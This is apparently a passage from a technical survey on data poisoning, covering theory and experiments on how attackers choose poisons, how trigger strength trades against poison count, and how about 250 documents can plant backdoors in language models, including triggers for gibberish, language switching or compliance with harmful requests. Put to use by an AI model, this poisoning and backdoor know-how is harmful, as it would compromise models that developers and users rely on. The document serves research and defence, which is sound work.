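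The proof relies on chance. In any particular dataset, an irrelevant feature may happen to match the outcome so closely that k poisons are enough to get it selected. Suppose there are 100,000 irrelevant features, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being this vulnerable. About 99% of datasets will then have at least one vulnerable feature, and an attacker who sees the records can find it. An attacker who knows only the distribution can't tell which feature is vulnerable, because the irrelevant features all have the same distribution. If this attacker guesses one feature, the attack succeeds 1 time in 20,000, and the limit on the size of each record prevents the attacker from targeting all of them at once.

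Both attackers can use the same poisons, which are k identical records with a value of 1 for the chosen feature, 0 for every other feature, and an outcome of 1. Deng and colleagues show that this is close to the best way to add any given feature. The data-aware attacker's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from choosing the feature. The drug company, which wants one particular feature, would gain much less from seeing the records. It could check whether its budget was large enough, but it should still write nearly the same poisons.

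The experiments measured how many poisons an attacker needed after seeing none, some or all of the training data. On artificial data with 300 records and 500,000 features, attackers who saw nothing needed far more poisons than those who saw everything. The results were similar on two genetic datasets, each with fewer than 200 patients and thousands of features, where seeing even half the records did not reveal the most vulnerable feature because so much of the apparent pattern was noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each pixel was a feature, the number of poisons fell much faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

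Deng and colleagues also sketch a proof for classification. The inputs are points on a plane, and the true boundary is a line through the centre at an unknown angle. If poisons make up a share ε of the data, an attacker who sees the data can raise the error by an amount proportional to ε. A data-oblivious attacker, who does not see it, can raise the error by at most an amount proportional to ε² on average, because a poison has an effect only if it lands close to the true line. At a share of 1%, the gap is roughly a hundredfold. The data-oblivious attacker also doesn't know the true line, so this gap overstates the value of knowing the training set alone.

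### Secrecy as a defence

Deng and colleagues infer from these results that developers can defend a model by keeping its training data secret. For example, several hospitals could jointly train a model using a cryptographic protocol that lets each of them see only its own records. A malicious participant would then be close to the data-oblivious attacker. The attacker may know the algorithm and the distribution, as long as the random draw of records stays secret, much as a cryptographic system can be public if its random key is secret. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect a model, is a separate defence that works even if the attacker sees all the data.

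Keeping the training data secret mainly prevents an attacker from finding the easiest target. It gives much less protection against someone who has already picked a target, and almost no protection against random label flips or a fixed trigger, which don't require seeing the other examples. Secrecy is also impractical for models trained on public web pages, because anyone can collect a large sample of the same pages. The MNIST experiment suggests that seeing part of the data can be enough for an attacker when the data contain a clear pattern.

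A developer may also be able to get the same protection by changing the algorithm. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that, in a general framework for corrupted samples, adversaries who see the sample are equivalent to those who do not. Both results can hold because Deng and colleagues fix the learning algorithm and the number of records, whereas the equivalence is about what some algorithm could achieve. Secrecy can therefore still matter a great deal to a developer committed to LASSO.

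### Knowing the test input

The attacker in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* has a narrow goal. It sees the training set, the test input and the input's correct label, and may then change a share η of the training examples. "Agnostic" means that there may be no available rule that fits the clean data perfectly.

The paper bases its argument on a learner that sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and has to predict one more. Even without an attacker, the learner will be wrong half the time. The obvious method is to predict whichever side came up more often. The number of heads usually differs from 5,000 by only about 50, so an attacker who can alter 1% of the tosses can usually decide which side is in the majority. If the next toss will be heads, the attacker changes 100 heads to tails, which leaves heads in the minority about 98% of the time and raises the learner's error from 50%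 to about 98%. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues proved in 2022 that every deterministic learner (one that always gives the same answer from the same data) can fail almost this badly in the agnostic setting.

A learner can protect itself by making some of its choices at random. If it picks 101 of the tosses at random and predicts their majority outcome, its sample will contain about one altered toss on average. One toss changes the result only when the vote is nearly tied, so the attacker raises the error by about 8 percentage points instead of 48. Ignoring most of the data reduces the learner's accuracy only slightly, because a bias too small to show up in 101 tosses has little effect on how often a prediction is right.

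This method fails if the attacker can see which 101 tosses the learner will use, since a budget of 100 changes is enough to turn every head among them into a tail. But *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that the randomness does not have to be private, only independent of the source of the data. The learner can instead calculate the share of all possible 101-toss samples that have a majority of heads, draw a random number r between 0 and 1, and predict heads if r is below that share. It then predicts heads exactly as often as before. An attacker who sees r can still move the share by only about 8 percentage points, and so can change the prediction only if r falls within that narrow range. The same conversion works for any randomised learner.

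For a general class of rules, the best learner's excess error grows as √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The error depends on d because an attacker who knows the test input can concentrate the poisons. For example, suppose 100 coins are tossed equally often and an attacker can alter 0.01% of all tosses. An attacker who knows which coin the learner will have to predict can alter only that coin's tosses, and so change 1% of them. Knowing the test input can thus multiply the attacker's effective budget by up to d.

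Collecting more data doesn't remove this error, although it lets a learner overcome random label errors. For every learner there is a fixed data source on which the attacker can force an excess error on the order of √(dη) at arbitrarily large sample sizes. The constants in the proof are too loose to predict actual damage. If dη is 0.0001, the lower bound on the excess error is about 0.03 percentage points and the upper bound is above 100%.

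### Models that no poison can produce

Even an attacker who knows everything cannot always make training produce the desired model. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate how many poisons an attacker would need to make training settle on a particular set of parameters w. Training can settle there only if the average gradient is zero:

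(average clean gradient at w) + ε · (average poison gradient at w) = 0

where ε is the number of poisons per clean example and can be greater than 1. The poisons have to cancel the clean gradient in size as well as direction. The gradient matching of Geiping and colleagues aligns only directions.

In least-squares regression, a single poisoned point can have an arbitrarily large gradient, because the loss keeps growing with the gap between prediction and outcome. An attacker who can use values of any size can therefore produce any model with any positive share of poisoned data, however small.

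Logistic regression, a standard method for training linear classifiers, limits what each poison can do. If w is a harmful model, the clean data usually push its weights back towards zero, and the poisons have to push them outwards. Let t be the margin by which the harmful model agrees with a poison's label. The poison's outward push is then

t / (1 + eᵗ)

The push is small when t is small, because the numerator is small, and when t is large, because the poison already fits the model so well that changing the weights hardly affects its loss. It peaks at about 0.28, when t is about 1.28. Dividing the inward push of the clean data by 0.28 therefore gives the minimum number of poisons per clean example, which Lu and colleagues call τ. If the inward push of the clean data is 0.1, τ is 0.36, and an attacker needs at least 36 poisons per 100 clean examples to produce the model.

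For a linear classifier with two classes, suitable poisons exist whenever the share is above τ, again if the inputs can take any value. Lu and colleagues tested this on a simple artificial dataset, aiming for models that got every answer wrong. Their attack succeeded when the share reached τ and failed below it. For neural networks, reaching a similar threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient.

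Below the threshold, an attacker cannot produce the particular model it was calculated for, but may still do damage. On MNIST, Lu and colleagues aimed for a logistic model with an accuracy 71 percentage points below normal. They calculated a threshold τ of 1.15, or 115 poisons per 100 clean images. With only 10 poisons per 100 clean images, their attack missed that model but still lowered accuracy by 64 points. They had used the two-class formula for a ten-class task. The limit they proved for ten classes is roughly 0.29, but 10 poisons per 100 is well below that too. To guarantee a model's accuracy, a developer would need to know the threshold for every harmful model an attacker might accept.

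Many of the poisons that caused that 64-point loss were also abnormal images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the pixel values to the range found in the clean data, the same number of poisons lowered accuracy by 27 points.

### Fewer poisons and a stronger trigger

A backdoor attacker can make an attack less conspicuous by using fewer poisoned examples or a fainter trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the rate at which the attacker can exchange one for the other, called the budget curve. In the paper's model, the clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts each example by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives it the other class's label. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength.

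How much a stronger trigger can make up for fewer poisons depends on whether the model learns new features during training. A model that does not can only adjust the weights on a fixed set of features. The poisons shift those weights in one direction by an amount proportional to πα, where π is the poisoned share and α is the trigger strength. The trigger moves an input a distance α in the same direction, so the input's score changes in proportion to πα². The same product governs Granziol and Flynn's saturation curve for linear regression. An attacker with a hundredth of the poisons therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong to be equally successful.

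Seddik and Seddik model feature learning by adding a single unit that squares its input. Training on the poisons gives this unit a weight proportional to πα², where π is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned and α is the trigger's strength, and the unit learns to detect the trigger. Its response to a triggered input is proportional to α², so the input's score shifts in proportion to πα⁴. An attacker with a hundredth of the poisons therefore needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong to produce the same shift.

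The table applies their small-share formulas to a case where the class centres are 3 standard deviations apart and the attacker wants 90% of triggered inputs to fool the model.

| Share of one class poisoned | Trigger strength without feature learning | Trigger strength with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 standard deviations | 6 standard deviations |
| 0.1% | 79 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

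The attacker gives up almost nothing for metric-level stealth in either case, because clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π². The trade-off is between two kinds of data-level stealth: using few poisoned examples and making each one look normal.

Seddik and Seddik simplify feature learning by pointing the detector in the best direction from the start. When they trained the direction as well, it reached 60% to 95% of its ideal overlap with the trigger. They checked the exponents on Gaussian data whose means and spreads came from three image collections, with 1% to 36% of a class poisoned. In a separate test, a weaker trigger was enough at every poisoned share when a neural network learned features than when the same network did not. None of these experiments directly tests the tiny poisoned shares that matter most for large models.

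The paper presents the result as a mechanism to explain experiments in which a roughly fixed number of poisons worked on language models of very different sizes. The formula supports only part of that claim. If a dataset grows a hundredfold and the number of poisons stays the same, π falls by a factor of 100 and the trigger must still become about 3.2 times as strong. Feature learning reduces the required increase but does not eliminate it.

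The strength a trigger needs also depends on its direction v. It is proportional to 1/√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance of the clean data within a class. Along any of the data's main axes of variation, doubling the natural spread therefore doubles the strength the attacker needs. Seddik and Seddik conclude the reverse, that a trigger can be weaker in a direction where the data already vary a lot, but this contradicts their formula. A trigger that blends into ordinary variation must be stronger or appear in more poisoned examples, and a weak trigger works best in a direction where clean examples hardly differ. To find such a direction, an attacker needs to know the covariance of the data, which they could estimate from a separate sample from the same source.

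## Experiments on classifiers and regression models

Experiments measure how much attackers gain from knowledge on particular models, whereas the theorems describe what they could gain in principle. Few researchers have compared random and chosen poisons with the same budget and goal. More often, they compare a heavily optimised attack with a simple rule, such as "label trucks as cars", that an attacker can follow without calculating any example's effect. These comparisons are still useful because a good rule can provide much of the benefit of choosing poisons with almost none of the effort.

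### Lowering the accuracy of linear models

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2018) compared an optimised attack with a simpler "statistical" one on linear regression models for health care, loans and house prices. The optimised attack used gradients to adjust each poisoned point. The statistical attack drew poisoned points from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, then pushed their values towards the ends of the permitted range. It generally did less damage, but it ran much faster and required little knowledge of how the model was trained.

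Three years later, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about linear classifiers in *The Hammer and the Nut*. Their heuristic places poisons where examples of one class are most common and gives them the label of the other class. In their experiments, it did about as much damage as attacks that solve the two-level problem, and sometimes more, with far less computation.

Other researchers kept the optimisation but made it easier. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* starts from a bad model and adds crafted poisons one at a time until training produces a model close to it. An attacker could obtain the bad model by training on many flipped labels. For models with a single best solution, the distance to the bad model shrinks with the square root of the number of poisons. This guarantee does not establish whether a different bad model would do more damage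 with the same number of poisons.

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, tried to find the most damaging attack for a fixed budget. They trained logistic regression on 30% of each of eight public datasets and tested it on the rest. The attacker adds points whose labels alternate between the two classes, and chooses only their features, to maximise the model's loss on the clean training data. They ran a standard solver from five random starting points to search for these features. The table gives results for five of the datasets, averaged over five splits of the data. The budget is a percentage of the clean training set.

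| Dataset | Accuracy lost at a 5% budget | Accuracy lost at a 20% budget | Time to compute the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 points | 26.7 points | 68 seconds at 5%, 10 seconds at 20% |
| College (type of university) | 14.4 | 18.5 | under 1 second |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 | 28.7 | under 1 second |
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 9.9 | under 1 second |
| Smarket (stock market direction) | 1.2 | 0.3 | under 1 second |

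On Spambase, 69 poisons among 1,380 emails were enough to do nearly all the damage. The stock market model had little accuracy to lose, because it was right only 51% of the time before the attack. Costa and colleagues did not test random poisons, so we don't know how much of the damage came from choosing the features well. Their results show that computing time is a small obstacle when the model is this simple, but the attacker still needs the whole training set and the victim's regularisation setting. Some of the poisons may be impossible in practice, because the solver can combine feature values in ways that no real email or tissue sample would.

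A fast solver may miss the best attack, so Costa and colleagues also tried to prove how much worse an attack could be. Let θ measure how strongly the model disagrees with an example's label. The loss on that example is log(1 + eᶿ), and its pull on the weights is proportional to α = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ). Solvers that search for a guaranteed optimum have trouble with this curved relation between α and θ. The reformulation relies on an inequality that holds for every θ and every α between 0 and 1:

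log(1 + eᶿ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αθ ≥ 0

The left side is zero only when α has its correct value. Training stops where the pulls of all the examples balance the regularisation, and at that point the products αθ add up to −2λ‖β‖², where β is the vector of weights and λ is the regularisation strength. The solver can therefore replace all the curved relations with one condition:

Σ [log(1 + eᶿ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α)] + 2λ‖β‖² ≤ 0

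This condition is convex, so a solver can handle it easily. The remaining difficulty is the product of the attacker's unknown features and the model's unknown weights.

Even with this improvement, none of 128 one-hour runs proved that an attack was the best possible, but the runs did set upper limits on how far an attack could raise the training loss. At a 5% budget, the limit for Spambase was 6% above the loss from the best attack found, so further computation could strengthen the attack only slightly. For Biopsy, the limit was 62% above, and a much stronger attack may exist. These limits apply to the loss, which can keep rising after accuracy has stopped falling.

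### Reducing a neural network to guesswork

The low-compute optimisation used on linear models does not carry over to deep networks. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* reports the strongest result for a broad goal, reducing a network to random guessing with 1% of points poisoned, but this result depends on conditions unusually favourable to the attacker.

The attack borrows from research on distributed training, in which several computers each send gradients to a central server. A compromised computer can send any gradient. In one existing strategy, Little Is Enough, the attacker estimates the average gradient from the uncompromised computers and how much their gradients vary, then sends a gradient that differs from the average by a chosen multiple of that variation. Someone who supplies training images can't send a gradient directly, so the researchers searched for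 images whose gradients were as close as possible to the malicious one.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a small network of 1.6 million parameters, adding poisons to every batch of training images. When poisons made up 1% of each batch and the network used plain gradient descent, training collapsed in three of four runs. Two other malicious gradients, one meant to reverse training and one meant to stall it, only slightly slowed training with the same share of poisons. The choice of objective therefore mattered at least as much as the computation. The random control used images of pure noise, so it gives little indication of how randomly mislabelled photographs would have compared.

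The attack failed to reduce accuracy to chance when the network used Adam, a common training method that rescales each step. At a 1% budget, the best validation accuracy barely changed, from 67.1% to 66.3%. At 20%, it fell to about 62%, and the network needed 17 to 34 passes through the data, instead of 4, to reach its best result. An attacker who could send gradients directly still reduced the network to chance under Adam with a 1% share, so having to act through images made the attacker much weaker.

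The attacker also knew the network's weights at every step and made new poisons each time, whereas someone who uploads images to a public website has to make the poisons once, before training begins. The researchers give no computing times, but they say the gradient calculations took too much computation for them to test larger models and datasets. The attack also became weaker when each poison had to stay close to a real image, a restriction that would have made the poisons harder to spot. The result shows that poisoning a small share of the data can in principle destroy a network, but it gives little reason to expect this from an outsider who can't watch the training.

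### Changing the answer for one photograph

Chosen poisons have done much better against networks when the goal is narrow, such as getting a particular image misclassified. On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the training images, changing no pixel by more than 16 of its 255 levels and leaving every label correct. They tried ten randomly picked target images and trained eight new networks on each poisoned dataset. The networks gave the target the attacker's chosen label 90% of the time.

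Three other crafted attacks provide a useful comparison, because they had the same budget and the same pixel limit:

| Attack | What the poisons aim for | Success on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Push the weights in the direction that would mislabel the target | 90% |
| MetaPoison | Simulate a few steps of training, using 24 networks | 42.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Surround the target in the network's internal features | 3.75% |
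| Poison Frogs | Resemble the target in the network's internal features | 1.25% |

Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope work well when the victim keeps an existing network and retrains only its last layer, because the internal features hardly change. A network trained from scratch learns new features, so the resemblance the attacker engineered mostly disappears. Crafting poisons therefore helps only if the quantity the attacker optimises still matters when the victim trains. On a shallower network with a looser pixel limit, Poison Frogs succeeded 52.5% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 78.75%.

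Small differences in training can also make a well-made attack fail more often. Developers often shift, crop or flip images at random during training. Gradient matching succeeded every time when neither the attacker nor the victim did this, but only 32.5% of the time when only the victim did. When Geiping and colleagues applied the same random changes while making the poisons, success rose to 91%, and they needed no additional networks.

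The attack has worked with even smaller shares of larger datasets. On ImageNet, changing 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels per pixel fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 80% of the time. Geiping and colleagues also changed 0.1% of the images by up to 32 levels per pixel and uploaded the dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. The attacker's chosen label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs and was the top prediction in one.

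All these experiments concern one target at a time. An attacker with several targets has to move the model towards several wrong answers with the same poisons, and the gradients for different targets may point in different directions. A budget that is enough for one photograph may therefore not be enough for a dozen.

### Why average success rates mislead

Researchers usually pick targets at random and report the average success rate. The September 2026 version of *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* shows that success can vary widely around this average. The researchers used gradient matching to try to make networks mistake each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes for each of the nine other classes. Each of these 900 attacks poisoned 1% of the training images and was tested on eight newly trained networks. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks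 fooled every network, while 17% fooled fewer than four in ten.

The researchers found that they could often tell easy targets from hard ones without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks from different random starting points and recorded each network's answer for every test image after each of 40 passes through the data. The share of correct answers is the image's ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA:

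EPA = (1/MN) · Σ Σ 1{fₘ,ₙ(x) = y}

Here M is the number of networks, N is the number of passes, and the term inside the sums is 1 when network m gives image x its correct label y after pass n, and 0 otherwise. A high EPA means that networks learn the image early and keep classifying it correctly. An image with a low EPA tends to lie close to the boundary between classes, where a small shift can change the predicted label.

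They then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, which took 72,000 attacks. Among the planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on high-EPA images and 94% on low-EPA images. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a photograph of a car with an EPA of 0.999 and 99% of the time on another with an EPA of 0.03.

Clean networks almost always misclassified that second car, so the poison may have contributed little to some of the successful attacks on it. Two further tests suggest that this does not explain the whole pattern. In the first, the researchers compared two groups of planes that clean networks had classified correctly with over 98% confidence at the end of training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time in the group with an average EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time in the group with an average EPA of 0.925, even though final confidence was slightly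 higher in the second group. In the second test, the victim retrained only the last layer of a network, and the researchers considered only images that every clean model classified correctly. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 50% of the high-EPA images and 95% of the low-EPA ones.

EPA is better at identifying extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 planes picked at random, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching and −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. The negative relationship did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the high-EPA images and 25% of the low-EPA ones. The researchers suspect that the networks had not learned this dataset well enough for changes in their answers to be informative.

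EPA also ignores which wrong answer the attacker wants. Ships were a good example of why this matters: on average, attacks aimed at the hardest wrong class succeeded 67% of the time, and those aimed at the easiest succeeded 93% of the time. The poisoning distance takes the wrong answer into account. It is the smallest single step along the gradient that makes a clean model give the wrong label:

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which f(x; w − ηg) = the attacker's label

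Here w is the clean model's weights and g is the gradient of the loss on image x with the attacker's label. The researchers also used Lu and colleagues' formula to calculate the minimum share of poisons needed to produce the stepped model. Each measure correctly ranked the hardest wrong class above the easiest for eight of the ten kinds of object, and both were wrong for horses.

Calculating the distance for all nine wrong answers took 1.3 seconds per image, and calculating the minimum share took about 30 seconds. A gradient-matching experiment took up to 1 hour and 40 minutes. EPA needs much more computation because it requires many complete training runs, although one set of runs covers every test image.

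### A larger budget does not rescue a hard target

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* found that adding poisons did little to overcome a target's difficulty, in a test on ten of the hardest CIFAR-10 images and ten of the easiest. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased success on the hard images only from 64% to 73%, with some fluctuation in between. On the easy images, a budget of 0.1% (50 poisons) was enough for 70% success, about the same as with 5% (2,500 poisons) on the hard images.

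The results for dogs were different. At a 0.1% budget, attacks succeeded on 26% of the high-EPA dogs and 66% of the low-EPA dogs, but at 1% both rates were above 96%. The gap can close when even the hardest targets in a class are fairly easy to attack. The finding that some targets resist larger budgets is based on small groups of images and one kind of attack, so it does not establish a fixed limit.

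The researchers recommend that people who evaluate attacks report success on the hardest targets, which they call the worst case, meaning the worst case for the attacker. A defender should usually assume that an attacker who can choose any target will pick an easy one. The researchers accordingly advise defenders to rank their inputs by EPA and give the most vulnerable ones extra protection, such as manual inspection, a check on whether several models disagree, or a certified defence. Where one particular mistake would be especially harmful, defenders can use the poisoning distance to see which inputs are closest to it.

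To follow this advice, a defender must have the important inputs in advance and a clean dataset for training the comparison models. Calculating EPA also requires correct labels, though the paper offers the most common prediction as a substitute for the true label. Among the 40% of images with the most consistent predictions, that prediction was correct 98% of the time, but over all images it was correct only 80% of the time. If networks consistently make the same mistake on an image, this method will wrongly rate the image as safe.

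An attacker can calculate the same measures. The researchers consider this a limited risk, since attackers could already find easy targets by trial and error. But their timings suggest that the measures could save considerable time, at least for an attacker who has a good copy of the model and doesn't mind which input it gets wrong.

### Choosing a rare class

An attacker also needs no optimisation to target a whole class if that class is rare. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, studied a network that identifies vehicles from sound recorded at road junctions in Melbourne. The dataset has about 9,600 clips in six classes, of which cars make up 84% and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen truck clips, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars.

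The resulting networks classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack. This is still random poisoning because the attacker chooses only which class to mislabel and how, and needs no copy of the model or gradient. Flipping 48 labels drawn at random from the entire dataset would mislabel only one or two trucks on average.

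Dahme explains the unchanged accuracy with a simple bound. Suppose the target class makes up a share β of the test set and the attack affects no other class. Then

loss of overall accuracy = β × (loss of accuracy within the class) ≤ β

Even if the network misclassified every truck, overall accuracy would fall by at most 2.7 percentage points, which a developer might attribute to ordinary variation between training runs. For a class that makes up 0.1% of the data, the limit would be 0.1 points. This limit applies to both random and targeted poisons because it depends only on which predictions change.

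Dahme presents the bound as valid for any attack, but it fails if the poisons also cause errors in other classes. If the network began to mistake cars for trucks, accuracy could fall much further. The bound also doesn't indicate how many poisons an attack needs.

The experiment is less dramatic than "0.5% of labels" suggests, because the training set contained only about 182 trucks and the attacker mislabelled roughly a quarter of them. A network that always answered "car" would be right about 84% of the time, only three points below the clean network. If the clean network had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying 96% of them after the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Accuracy did not change, so the clean network may already have been poor at identifying trucks. The reported percentages also fit a test set of only 39 trucks, and one of the larger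 attacks reportedly flipped 192 truck labels, more than the training set contained. The experiment is worth repeating on a larger dataset, although the arithmetic behind the bound doesn't depend on this result.

Dahme also stamped a small white patch on the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the mislabelled trucks to create a backdoor. The network mistook 94.9% of trucks for cars with or without the patch, because so few correctly labelled trucks were left that the wrong labels alone were enough to mislead it.

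Developers can detect this attack by checking accuracy separately for each class, if the test labels are correct and the class has enough test examples. Dahme also proposes recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the labels and verifying it before training. This would reveal labels changed after the fingerprint was taken, but not false labels that a dishonest annotator supplied before then.

### A ranking that gained nothing

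Choosing examples can also give no advantage. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared ranked and random selection on two collections of network traffic, where the task is to separate attacks from harmless activity. The researchers mainly tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which are already trained on many other tables. Each time these models make predictions, they take 2,000 labelled rows as examples, called the context, and their weights stay the same. The researchers also trained XGBoost, a conventional model, on the rows they selected.

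In this test the attacker could not alter any row or label, only influence which genuine rows the model would see. Nassiri and colleagues ranked the rows by their distance to the nearest row of the opposite class:

dᵢ = the smallest distance from row i to any row with a different label

Rows with a small distance look most like the other class. The researchers filled up to 20% of the context with them and drew the rest at random. Over five trials, accuracy hardly changed. On the CIC-IDS2017 traffic, it fell from 99.8% to 99.6% for TabPFN-2.5 and from 99.8% to 99.7% for TabICL. Accuracy on the test rows closest to the boundary showed no steady decline either.

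This is what the theory predicts when a ranking has little to do with the examples' true effects. The distance score doesn't measure how a row would affect the model's predictions. Nassiri and colleagues also calculated the distances before putting the columns on a common scale, so columns with large numbers could dominate the ranking even if they mattered little to the model. The rows were all genuine and correctly labelled, and the task was so easy that the models were almost always right. A score based on gradients, or a harder task, could have given a different result.

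Attackers needed far fewer rows when they could alter them instead of only carefully selecting ordinary ones. Nassiri and colleagues gave ten of the 2,000 rows the same artificial pattern and the label "harmless". On CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 then classified 96% of malicious rows carrying the pattern as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%. The pattern set some features to ten standard deviations above their average, so a simple check for extreme values might catch it. Flipping labels without adding a pattern had much less effect. With a 20% budget, it reduced accuracy to 98.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2% for TabICL.

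### When choosing pays

Calculating each poison's effect helps most when the attacker has to keep the labels correct and wants one particular mistake from a newly trained network. In that setting, poisons that only resembled the target almost never worked, while gradient matching usually did. If the attacker can change labels and would accept mistakes across a whole class, choosing the class may be enough, and choosing a rare one also keeps the damage from showing in overall accuracy.

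An attacker who wants to lower a linear model's accuracy can compute optimised poisons in seconds, though simple rules have sometimes worked just as well. It is harder to obtain the training data that the optimisation depends on. The 1% attack that reduced a deep network to guessing required the network's current weights at every step, so an outsider who can only submit data has much less to gain from optimising poisons for deep networks.

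An attacker who can choose the target may gain more from that choice than from improving the poisons or adding more of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, choosing an easy target helped about as much as increasing the budget fiftyfold.

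## Experiments on language models

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. An attacker may be able to poison the data for either stage. Most poisoning experiments on these models concern backdoors.

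### 250 documents at every size

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the share of the data they poisoned. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.001% of the data to create a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. The backdoor survived later fine-tuning. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the results did not show whether the attack's success depended on the share or the number of poisoned documents. The difference is substantial for a large model, because 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would be about 60,000 documents of 1,700 tokens each.

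Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the two explanations by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, in which gibberish followed a trigger. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

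The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model, so the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

This is partly because each training step averages gradients over a batch of examples, not over the whole dataset. If the batch size stays the same, a poisoned document therefore changes the model about as much in a collection of ten million documents as in one of a hundred million. A larger collection adds clean training steps, during which the model could forget the backdoor. But clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them only slowly changes how the model responds to it.

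### Changing the ratio and placement

Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, a published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% by changing the number of poisoned examples in a batch and how often a poisoned batch appeared. The attack's success depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples the model was trained on.

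Packing many poisons into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn a backdoor. In the most concentrated test, which used batches made up entirely of poisons, the attack needed about four batches, or some 4,000 examples. This number was about the same whether the model had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its pretraining. The number of poisons needed can therefore be constant across dataset sizes and still depend heavily on the behaviour and how the poisons are arranged.

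Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisons needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, using three dataset sizes in the same range. At each size, the language-switching backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisons. According to formulas the researchers fitted to the fine-tuning results, a hundredfold increase in data requires only three to five more poisons, though they caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

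The training settings mattered much more. Making each training step of GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteen times smaller raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In fine-tuning, poisoned examples worked best when scattered through the data. If they all came at the start, the clean training that followed mostly erased the backdoor. If they all came at the end, 100 were enough when the step size stayed constant, but the attack failed when the steps shrank as training went on. An outside attacker who cannot control the order of the data will usually get the scattered arrangement, which is the most effective.

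### Little work and a small trace

The pretraining attack is random poisoning because the attacker does not calculate each document's effect. It therefore takes little work, yet it needs only 250 documents and leaves little trace.

If all the documents in the largest collection were about as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and an auditor would have to read about 430,000 at random to have an even chance of finding a poisoned one. Standard tests of the model would not help much either, because a backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on all eight benchmarks that Souly and colleagues tried.

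Random label flipping requires more poisoned examples because clean examples of the same kind teach the model the right answer. A backdoor largely avoids this effect if its trigger doesn't appear in the clean data. The result therefore weakens the trade-off for backdoors, but it gives little reason to think that 250 random documents could lower a model's overall accuracy.

Only rarity hides these poisoned documents. Each contains hundreds of random tokens, so a program that checked every document for nonsense would be much more likely to find them than an auditor who read a sample. The program would also raise false alarms, because ordinary web data contain plenty of odd text.

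### Larger models and more harmful behaviours

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, far less than the leading commercial models. The results give a reason to expect that a small, fixed number of poisons would also work on those larger models, but they do not demonstrate it.

Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured compliance with harmful requests then, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will comply with or without a trigger. They leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as a harmful sequence of actions by an AI agent, would need more poisons.

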